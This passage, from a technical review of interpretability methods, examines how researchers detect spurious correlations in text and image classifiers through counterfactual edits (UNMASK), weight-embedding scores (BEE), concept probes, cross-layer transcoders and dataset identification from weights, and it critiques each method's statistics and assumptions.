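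The next step was to screen each trained model with examples that match the rule but have a different label, such as entailments whose hypothesis contains "not". If a model relies on the word "not", it should predict "contradiction" for these examples more often than for examples that don't match the rule. All ten patterns passed on both BERT and RoBERTa, but this evidence still comes only from the models' mistakes.

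Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the rule no longer matched but the label stayed the same. A program ran the rule on each new text, and Qwen3-32B worked out its label without being told what it should be. If either check failed, GPT-4o got the text back with comments and tried again. For each accepted edit they computed the change in the probability of the label *k* associated with the pattern:

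$$\Delta p = p_k(x^{\text{edited}}) - p_k(x)$$

(In the paper's printed formula, both terms refer to the edited text, which would always give zero, but the intended difference is clear from the surrounding text.) Since the edit removes the pattern, a negative Δ*p* corresponds to a positive Δ<sub>*k*</sub>. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used by the model if the average Δ*p* was below −0.03 and the drop was significant at the 1% level.

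One of their examples shows how hard it is to remove a pattern completely. The premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies this on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation lists "no", "not" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it does not match the edited hypothesis. But the hypothesis is as negative as before, and a model that treats "cannot" like "not" would barely change its prediction, so the test would understate how much the model relies on negation.

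### What BERT used and RoBERTa did not

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and three training runs of each model gave the same result. The changes in the table are in percentage points. They appear to be for BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were smaller than 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
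|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Shared words equal to more than half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Shared words above 40% of all the different words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
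| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
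| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The nine confirmed patterns amount to fewer than nine separate discoveries, because three are versions of word overlap and five involve negative or absolute words. The odds ratio also did not predict the effect on the model well. The pattern that caused the largest change had an odds ratio of 3.49, and the pattern with the highest ratio, 10.01, failed the test on both models.

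That failure to confirm an effect is weak evidence that neither model uses the pattern, though Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as a sign that neither does. They had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation in the hypothesis. The average change of −7.4 points is larger than two of the changes they confirmed on BERT, but with so few pairs the plausible range runs from about −17 to +2. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. About 70 pairs would have been enough to confirm it if the average and the spread had stayed the same.

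The pairing of "there" or "is" with "no" is a better example of a correlation that a model ignores. It has an odds ratio of 5.39 and was tested on 78 pairs of texts. BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's average change was about a tenth of its standard error.

This result also eases the concern that some edits changed the correct label. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had altered the label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a model with perfect understanding would lower its probability of "contradiction" by about 10 points on average, which is well past the threshold and similar to many of the changes in the table. The five cases were borderline, and on a more lenient reading none had altered the label, so the real distortion is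 probably smaller. Both models also received the same edited texts, so if the edits for "there" and "no" had often changed the meaning, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have reacted to them too. This comparison doesn't ease the concern for the six patterns confirmed on both models, because both reacted to those edits.

### Sentiment words

In film reviews, UNMASK found no pattern that the model used. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, where the filter had selected words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five of the patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed the probability of the associated label by an average of −0.26 points in SST-2 and −0.67 in IMDB, and none of the changes was significant.

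They had expected this, since they regard sentiment words as part of what the task measures, unlike word overlap and negation in MNLI. The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that BERT ignores the words. An edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review has to keep the review negative, so other words must still express the criticism. A model that reads the sentiment from the whole review would then give almost the same answer. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased information about the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's embeddings, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%, which suggests that it was using something closely related to them. They also describe the patterns as correlations that models have learned to ignore. The test doesn't support that claim, because it covers only dependence on particular words when the meaning stays the same.

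### Several patterns in one edit

Many texts match several patterns at once. The edit to the sentences about Nepalese temples removed four patterns together, and UNMASK attributed the whole change in probability to each of them. If the probability had fallen by 12 points, UNMASK would have attributed all 12 to each pattern, even if their separate effects were 6, 3, 2 and 1. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call the measured change an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

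Even that holds only if the other changes shift the prediction in the same direction. Suppose removing one pattern lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points, but the same rewrite also reduces the number of shared words, which raises the probability by 5 points. The measured fall would be 3 points, less than the pattern's own effect.

Joint edits matter most for CivilComments, where the measured changes were much larger than in MNLI. All ten patterns passed on both models. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, compared with 49.4 for words for sexual orientation and 66.8 for insults such as "idiot". But a comment that names a religion may also contain an insult and address the reader as "you", and a single edit could have removed all three, so the 43.0-point drop does not isolate the effect of naming a religion.

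The edits may also have made the comments milder. The human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their label, but a comment can remain toxic while becoming less abusive, and a good classifier might then reasonably lower the probability it assigns to the toxic label.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test in which each edit removed one pattern and preserved the others. On BERT, all ten patterns except interjections passed. Interjections had lowered the probability by 24.3 points in the joint edits, but the change was no longer significant when only they were removed (*p* = 0.068). Much of the 24.3 points may therefore have come from the other words that the joint edits removed.

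## Evidence from a model's weights and internal features

Păduraru and colleagues chose firefighters for their generated pictures because of patterns they had found in a classifier's weights. They had compared the weights for each ImageNet class with the embeddings of a long list of phrases, looking for phrases unusually similar to one class. They call the method BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings), though a 2024 version was called ConceptDrift. BEE doesn't require misclassified pictures, so it can look for learned correlations even when the data contain no counterexamples.

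### From a class name to trained weights

BEE requires a model *M* that places inputs and phrases in the same embedding space. Păduraru and colleagues used CLIP for images and a text model, mGTE, for online comments. They put a linear probe on top, with one list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* for each class. Such weights often start as random numbers, but BEE starts them at the embedding of the class's name:

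$$w_k^0 = M(\text{name of class } k)$$

Before any training, the probe therefore picks the class whose name best fits the input. Training then moves the weights. In plain gradient descent, an example with embedding *x* and label *y* changes them by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k\big)\,x$$

where η is the step size and **1**[*y*=*k*] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probe gives a landbird picture a probability of 0.7 for "landbird", the update adds 0.3η times the picture's embedding to the landbird weights and subtracts the same amount from the waterbird weights. The embedding represents the whole picture, so the update includes the forest as well as the bird. Over thousands of pictures, the landbird weights move towards whatever landbird pictures contain and waterbird pictures lack. Păduraru and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales these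 steps, and they reset the weights to length 1 after each update, but the weights still come from the embeddings of whole pictures.

The phrases come from the training data. For images, a captioning model (GIT-Large) describes each picture, and YAKE, the keyword extractor that B2T also uses, picks phrases from the captions. For text, YAKE picks phrases directly from the comments. The filter based on Llama and WordNet then removes class-related words from the phrases, so "bird in a bamboo forest" becomes "bamboo forest". Filtering left 294 phrases for Waterbirds, 280 for CelebA, 587 for CivilComments and 368,170 for ImageNet, for which Păduraru and colleagues used only WordNet.

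### The positive score

BEE scores a phrase *c* for class *k* by its similarity to the weights of that class, minus its lowest similarity to the weights of any class:

$$s_k^{+}(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

The dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the embedding of "firefighter" is (0.96, 0.28).

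| Class | Weights | Similarity to "firefighter" | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Ambulance | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Peafowl | (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0 |

The subtraction removes phrases that are similar to every class. If "daytime" had a similarity of 0.50 to all three classes, it would score 0 for each.

With three or more classes, a positive score does not imply a positive correlation. "Ambulance" scores 0.52 here only because a firefighter is less like a peafowl than like an ambulance, and a firefighter in the picture could still lower the probability of "ambulance". On ImageNet, a phrase scores 0 for the class it resembles least and normally scores above 0 for the other 999, so only the ranking is informative.

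### Two versions of the negative score

Păduraru and colleagues give two different formulas for negatively correlated concepts. In the main text the score is the similarity with its sign reversed:

$$s_k^{-}(c) = -\,w_k \cdot M(c)$$

The proof in their appendix uses a different formula, which also compares the classes:

$$s_k^{-}(c) = -\,w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} \big(-w_{k'} \cdot M(c)\big) = \max_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot M(c) - w_k \cdot M(c)$$

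For "firefighter" and the class "peafowl", the main-text score is −0.28 and the appendix score is 0.96 − 0.28, or 0.68. If a phrase such as "sonnet" had a similarity of 0.10 to all three classes, it would not help distinguish between them. Yet its main-text score for "peafowl" would be −0.10, which ranks it above "firefighter" as a negative concept. Its appendix score would be 0, which ranks it below "firefighter".

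The appendix proves that with two classes, a phrase's positive score for one class equals its negative score for the other. Let *a* and *b* be the phrase's similarities to classes 0 and 1. Then

$$s_0^{+} = a - \min(a,b), \qquad s_1^{-} = \max(a,b) - b$$

The two scores are equal because min(*a*, *b*) + max(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.20, both scores are 0.10. The main-text formula would give −0.20 for the negative score, so the symmetry holds only for the appendix formula. The discrepancy shouldn't affect the two-class experiments, because they used one class's positive concepts as the other's negative concepts.

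### Where to cut the list

To decide how many phrases to report for a class, BEE sorts all the phrases' scores from highest to lowest and smooths them with a moving average. It then draws a straight line from the first score to the last and cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below the line.

Suppose the six scores are 0.50, 0.46, 0.42, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with no smoothing. The line passes through 0.50, 0.41, 0.32, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.05. The fourth score is furthest below the line, by 0.08, so BEE keeps four phrases, including the one that scored only 0.15.

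This rule adapts to each class, but it has no minimum score. Dividing all six scores by 100 would leave the cut in the same place, so a classifier that barely responded to any of the phrases could get a list just as long. The length of a list therefore doesn't measure how much a model relies on spurious correlations.

### What the lists contain

Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE's concepts for Waterbirds with those of three earlier methods: B2T, which uses a model's mistakes, and SpLiCE and Lg, which use only the data.

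| Method | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| B2T | Forest, woods, tree, branch | Ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| SpLiCE | Bamboo, perched, rainforest | Flying |
| Lg | Forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree | Beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |
| BEE | Forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | Swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond |

All four methods identified the forest background, and three also identified the water background. Waterbirds is not a hard test of this, because the background is strongly correlated with the class in the data and standard networks also rely on it. A method that described only the data would therefore produce much the same list as one that examined the model.

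BEE's lists also repeat the same findings in different phrases. Of the 22 top phrases for "landbird", 14 include the word "forest". The summary for "waterbird" includes "flying", but the full list has only phrases such as "flying over the water", and the list for "landbird" includes "flying through a forest". The water and the forest probably account for those scores. A correlation with flying itself would be more interesting, because it would come from the cut-out birds and not from the backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues controlled.

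The zero point of the CelebA scores may be wrong. "Man" and "large" both score 0.123 for "not blond", and "close" scores 0.121, but a classifier is unlikely to treat "large" as such strong evidence about hair colour. A likelier explanation is that CLIP's text embeddings share a large component. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted it before fitting SpLiCE's weights, but the standard version of BEE leaves it in. If this component is closer to the weights for "not blond", it raises every phrase's score for that class by the same amount.

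Such a bonus could also explain why BEE returned no phrases for "blond". With two classes, a phrase scores above zero only for the class it is closer to, and a large enough bonus would make all 280 phrases closer to "not blond". Păduraru and colleagues instead take the empty list to mean that feminine features did not influence the classifier. Subtracting the score for "woman" from the score for "man" would cancel the bonus and help decide between the two explanations.

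On ImageNet, some high-scoring phrases may describe things that look like the class rather than objects that appear with it. For the class "crossword", "man reading a newspaper" scores 0.290, "crochet squares" 0.283 and "checkerboard" 0.238. People solve crosswords in newspapers, but photographs of crosswords seldom include crochet. The classifier is probably responding to grids of squares, which are part of what a crossword looks like. The filter removes words related to the class, but it doesn't catch a core feature that appears in the name of another object.

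### Adding the concepts to CLIP's descriptions

To test the lists, Păduraru and colleagues added the concepts to CLIP's written descriptions of the classes, giving each class one description per concept. Only the description that best fits the picture counts. They did the same for comments, using mGTE. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Concepts from | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
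|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 33.1 | 80.2 |
| B2T | 48.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 88.0 | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 48.1 | 82.5 | 67.2 | 90.2 | – | – |
| Lg | 46.1 | 85.9 | 50.6 | 87.2 | – | – |
| BEE | 50.3 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 85.7 | 53.2 | 71.0 |

On Waterbirds, using only the positive concepts lowered average accuracy to 67.9%, and using only the negative concepts lowered it to 60.9%. Either change removed the gain in worst-group accuracy. The cutting rule also helped. Keeping the 30 highest-scoring phrases for each class gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.3%, and keeping the top 20% gave 46.1%.

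This is weak evidence about what the trained probe had learned, because the test doesn't use the probe. It gives the descriptions to the original CLIP instead, and any list that covers both kinds of background should help CLIP. Three other methods came within about four points of BEE on Waterbirds, although two of them don't use a trained classifier's behaviour. On CivilComments, the worst group gained 20.1 points while the average fell by 9.2. Labelling more comments offensive could produce the same pattern, if most comments are harmless and the worst group consists of offensive ones.

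### Training without counterexamples

A second experiment did involve the probe's weights. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training data, so that all landbirds were on land and all waterbirds on water. They then trained probes with a penalty for each concept *c* on a chosen list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(c) = \frac{100^2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[w_k \cdot M(c) - \bar{s}(c)\Big]^2$$

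Here *K* is the number of classes and *s̄*(*c*) is the concept's average similarity to the weights of all the classes. The penalty is zero when the concept is equally similar to every class. If "forest" had a similarity of 0.30 to "landbird" and 0.20 to "waterbird", both would be 0.05 from the average, and the penalty would be 25. Training adds a tenth of the average penalty across concepts to the usual loss. If the other concepts had similar penalties, even this small difference would add 2.5 to the loss, much more than the 0.69 that results from guessing between two classes.

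The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.2 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Group DRO | 38.9 | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| Penalty with random concepts | 46.6 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| Penalty with Lg's concepts | 50.4 | 8.3 | – |
| Penalty with BEE's concepts | 57.9 | 10.4 | 31.3 |

The row with random concepts makes this the best evidence for BEE's lists. With the same penalty and training data, BEE's phrases gave 11.3 points more than random phrases on Waterbirds and 12.2 more on CivilComments. The random phrases came from the same filtered pool, so some probably named forests or water too, which would make the comparison stricter. Lg's list also names forests and lakes but helped less, so the exact wording or the number of phrases must matter. On CelebA, the penalty made almost no difference. Either BEE missed the concepts that mattered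 there, or making the weights equally similar to a word such as "man" does little to stop a classifier from responding to men in photographs.

### From a score to a change in probability

A learned spurious correlation changes the predicted probabilities, while BEE's score measures a similarity between two lists of numbers. An assumption connects them. In these probes the logit of class *k* is 100 times *w<sub>k</sub>* · *x*. Suppose that adding a concept to a picture moved its embedding by an amount ε in the direction of the concept's text embedding. With two classes, the difference between the logits would then change by

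$$100\,\varepsilon\,\big(w_0 - w_1\big)\cdot M(c)$$

For a phrase with a positive score for class 0, the log-odds of that class increase by 100ε times the score. "Forest" has a score of 0.047 for "landbird", so adding a forest would multiply the odds of "landbird" by 1.6 if ε were 0.1, and by about 10 if ε were 0.5. Nobody has measured ε for these concepts, and it could vary by concept and by picture. The text embedding might also point in a different direction from the change that a real forest makes, since CLIP puts texts and pictures in separate regions of the space. The highest score for "waterbird", 0.115 for "swimming in the water", is more than twice the score of "forest" for "landbird", but its effect on the probabilities may not be more than twice as large.

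For a text classifier, the score is closer to a measurement because a phrase is a possible input. In the CivilComments probe, "hate" scores 0.0137 for "offensive". Ignoring any constant the layer adds, a comment consisting only of that word would have a logit difference of 1.37, or a probability of 0.80 for "offensive". "Hypocrisy", which scores 0.047, would get a probability of 0.99. The effect may be different in a full sentence, as with the single words that Gardner and colleagues gave to ALBERT.

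The generated pictures of firefighters, newspapers and shrimp confirmed that three of BEE's concepts changed a classifier's predictions. Păduraru and colleagues don't report how they chose these three from several hundred thousand phrases. Editing pictures for a random sample of the top-ranked phrases would show how often a high-scoring phrase affects the classifier's predictions.

### Correlations that were there before training

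BEE's score uses the probe's final weights and doesn't subtract the initial similarity. The probe's initial weights for "waterbird" are CLIP's embedding of a word that contains "water", so "lake" could easily have scored above zero before training. If a phrase scored 0.08 before training and 0.10 afterwards, only 0.02 would be due to the new dataset. Computing the score with both the initial and the final weights would separate the similarity that was already there from what the probe learned in training.

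CLIP evidently has such associations, since its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.2% with plain descriptions and no training on that dataset. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image embeddings into 50 concepts, compares them with written descriptions to identify the spurious ones, and removes those. This improved CLIP's predictions on Waterbirds, CelebA and a collection of wildlife photographs, again with no classifier trained on those datasets.

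Păduraru and colleagues consider the dataset the main source of the spurious correlations for ImageNet. The source matters for repairing the training data, but it matters less for finding out whether the finished classifier relies on the concept, since an inherited correlation can cause the same mistakes.

### Directions that contain more than the concept

Reading a concept from weights or embeddings also assumes that the direction used for "firefighter" represents only firefighters. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, and many that showed firefighters presumably also showed trucks. Suppose that its embedding of "firefighter" is 0.8 times a direction for people in helmets plus 0.6 times a direction for trucks. If a classifier's "fire truck" weights responded only to trucks, they would still have a similarity of 0.6 to "firefighter".

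Researchers more often find such directions by training a linear probe to tell pictures with a concept from pictures without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested what these probes learn, using 148 kinds of object and the internal features of a ResNet-50. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected the probe's false positives, such as pictures with no horse that it had classified as "horse", and trained a second probe to accept them. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any pictures of horses.

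On new pictures, half of which showed the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained on false positives 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe can therefore get most of its accuracy above chance from things that accompany the object. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the probe for "car", they saw roads and vegetation. The probe for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph.

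The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the 74%, because the method itself made the two probes somewhat similar. Both learned from the same 50 pictures without the object, and the false positives for the second probe were selected using the first.

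Probes identify concepts less reliably when the concepts are strongly correlated in the training data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes performed equally well until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.5, and then got worse. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between landbirds and land backgrounds is about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper used other data and may measure correlation somewhat differently, but a probe for "land background" trained on Waterbirds would probably also respond to the birds.

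### Concepts found without words

BEE can only report phrases that a captioning model has produced and the filters have kept. In the MRI experiment by Won and colleagues, a network relied on the scanner's field strength, which no caption would mention, so BEE could not report it. Păduraru and colleagues add that some pixel-level cues may disappear from CLIP's embeddings, in which case a probe on CLIP could neither learn nor reveal them.

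Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, find concepts in the classifier's own features instead. They cut pictures into patches, record each patch's features just before the last layer, and look for a small number of recurring patterns that add up to those features. They treat each pattern as an unnamed concept. To decide which concepts are spurious, they take the pictures the classifier gets wrong, shift the features in the direction that would reduce the loss, and check which concepts appear or disappear.

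For a class *y*, the score of a concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\big)$$

*E*<sub>FN</sub> is the increase in the share of pictures with the concept among the missed pictures of class *y*. *E*<sub>FP</sub> is the decrease in that share among the pictures wrongly assigned to *y*. Suppose a classifier misses 20 landbirds, and the nudge raises the number with the foliage concept from 4 to 16. The classifier also mislabels 10 waterbirds as landbirds, and the nudge reduces the number with foliage from 9 to 3. Both terms and the score are 0.6. For a bill concept, the number might rise from 15 to 17 among the missed landbirds and fall from 3 to 2 among the mislabeled waterbirds, which gives a score of 0.1. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious.

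They describe the method as a test on misclassified examples, but it is also a way of reading the weights. With two classes and a linear last layer, the nudge to the features *a* is

$$a' = a + d\,(1 - p_y)\,\big(w_y - w_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The direction is the difference between the two classes' weights, regardless of the starting picture. The step size *d* was 20,000, so the result probably depends more on the weights than on the picture. Like BEE, the method then identifies which concepts point in the direction of those weights, but it takes the concepts from the features rather than from words.

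On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts matched the backgrounds. An image-labelling program described the patches for one landbird concept as bamboo, and those for a waterbird concept as waves and sea. When Vitry and colleagues removed the high-scoring concepts from the features of each test picture, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. It was 43.7% when they removed the same number of concepts at random. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the high-scoring concepts, because the predictions changed while the weights stayed the same.

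The CelebA results are less clear. Removing the concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the random control reached 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the gain might not be specific to those concepts. The concepts were also only weakly related to gender. The patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair, and Lg's list for "blond" also includes "woman long hair", even though captions seldom mention hair length. A person still had to look at the patches to name the concept.

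The method also shares the main limitation of other error-based evidence, which is the need for misclassified examples. Vitry and colleagues say that applying it to a model that makes few errors may require specially collected pictures.

### Tracing concepts through the layers

The last layer shows which features a network uses, but not how earlier layers produced them. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace concepts through all the layers of a vision transformer. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's computation with a dictionary of 6,144 features, only a few dozen of which are active at a time. Pictures that strongly activate a feature suggest what it represents, such as wheels or graffiti.

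The transcoder's weights give the strength of the connection from a feature *s* to a later feature *t*. To find out what a class depends on, Chen and colleagues pick a feature *t* that strongly influences the class's logit. They then compare the strength of each connection to *t* with how often the two features are active together in pictures of the class.

| | Strong connection | Weak connection |
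|---|---|---|
| **Often active together** | "Causal" | "Non-discriminative" |
| **Rarely active together** | "Spurious" | Not of interest |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the "spurious" group for "hummingbird" included bird feeders, and the one for "freight car" included graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had found both in other networks by a different method. The "non-discriminative" group contains concepts that occur with a class in the data but that the model appears not to use.

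However, the group names "causal" and "spurious" don't match the definitions based on class-neutral concepts. A forest appears with 95% of the landbirds in Waterbirds, so a network trained on those pictures would have a forest feature that is often active and strongly connected, and the method would label it "causal". Chen and colleagues intend the comparison for an unbiased collection, and they combined three image collections to get closer to one. Conversely, a core feature that is seldom visible, such as a duck's feet, could be put in the "spurious" group, so a person still has to decide which features belong to the class.

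A strong connection between features that are rarely active together may also be an artefact. Chen and colleagues note that interference between unrelated features can produce large weights. For 50 ImageNet classes, they set the ten most strongly connected features to their average values. The supervised transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when they ranked connections by raw strength, and to 44% when they multiplied strength by how often the features were active together. Setting random features to their averages lowered it to 66%. Connections between features that are rarely active together are thus the least reliable, and the "spurious" group consists of these connections. The agreement with earlier work on two classes is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how removing the feeder or graffiti feature affects the predictions.

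Chen and colleagues ran a test on Waterbirds using a probe on CLIP. They identified the features involved in the probe's predictions for pictures with water and for pictures with land. They kept the features common to both, which should represent the birds, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for removing SpLiCE's land concepts and 22% for neutralising random features. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

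These are only two of the four groups, and both have land backgrounds. A change that simply made the probe favour "waterbird" would also have raised one figure and lowered the other. It would have lowered accuracy on landbirds on water too, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for that group. The procedure also starts by sorting pictures by background, so it removes a correlation that was already known.

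Failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that spurious correlations may not be visible in the geometry of a model's features, and that sparse autoencoders, which also rewrite a model's features as a few active dictionary entries, often find nothing on data unlike their training data. The transcoder is limited too, because it imitates the parts of each layer that process one patch at a time and captures only indirectly how patches influence each other.

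### Recognising a dataset by its correlations

If training on a dataset leaves particular correlations in the weights, it might be possible to identify the dataset from the weights. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) tried this with small text classifiers in *idSCD*. For each model, they used BEE's positive score to fill a table of keywords and classes. They then correlated the inspected model's table with that of a model trained only on the dataset in question. A high correlation suggests that the inspected model's training data included that dataset.

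They used four collections of texts labelled by emotion, three of English texts labelled by the writer's native language, and five groups of medical abstracts on different topics. In a first test, they trained one model on all 12 datasets and another on all but one, then subtracted the second model's table from the first's. Whichever dataset they left out, the difference was most similar to that dataset's table.

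All the models started from the same pretrained network, so an association that came only from pretraining should appear in every table and largely cancel out in the subtraction. The differences therefore suggest that training on a new dataset leaves its own associations in the weights. These associations need not be spurious, because Gobeajă and colleagues removed the class names from the keywords but not other words related to the classes, so "weeping" could count towards the match for "sad".

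In a more realistic test, which needs no model trained without the dataset, the method had an AUC of 0.98 on the emotion collections (0.5 is chance). It beat four existing methods there and on the medical abstracts, but did slightly worse than the best of them on the native-language collections. Gobeajă and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small number of shared keywords. Two of the native-language collections shared only about 15% of their keywords, compared with 20% in the other groups.

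The keywords may account for part of the success. A keyword extractor chose up to 5,000 of them separately for each model, apparently from that model's training texts, and the table contains zeros for any keyword that was not chosen. A model trained with a dataset would have nonzero rows for many of that dataset's keywords, and a model trained without it would have zeros. The pattern of zeros could reveal whether a model was trained with the dataset even if the weights contained no information. Giving every model the same keywords, with no zeros, would test the weights alone. It would also be closer to a real audit, where the auditor doesn't have the training texts.
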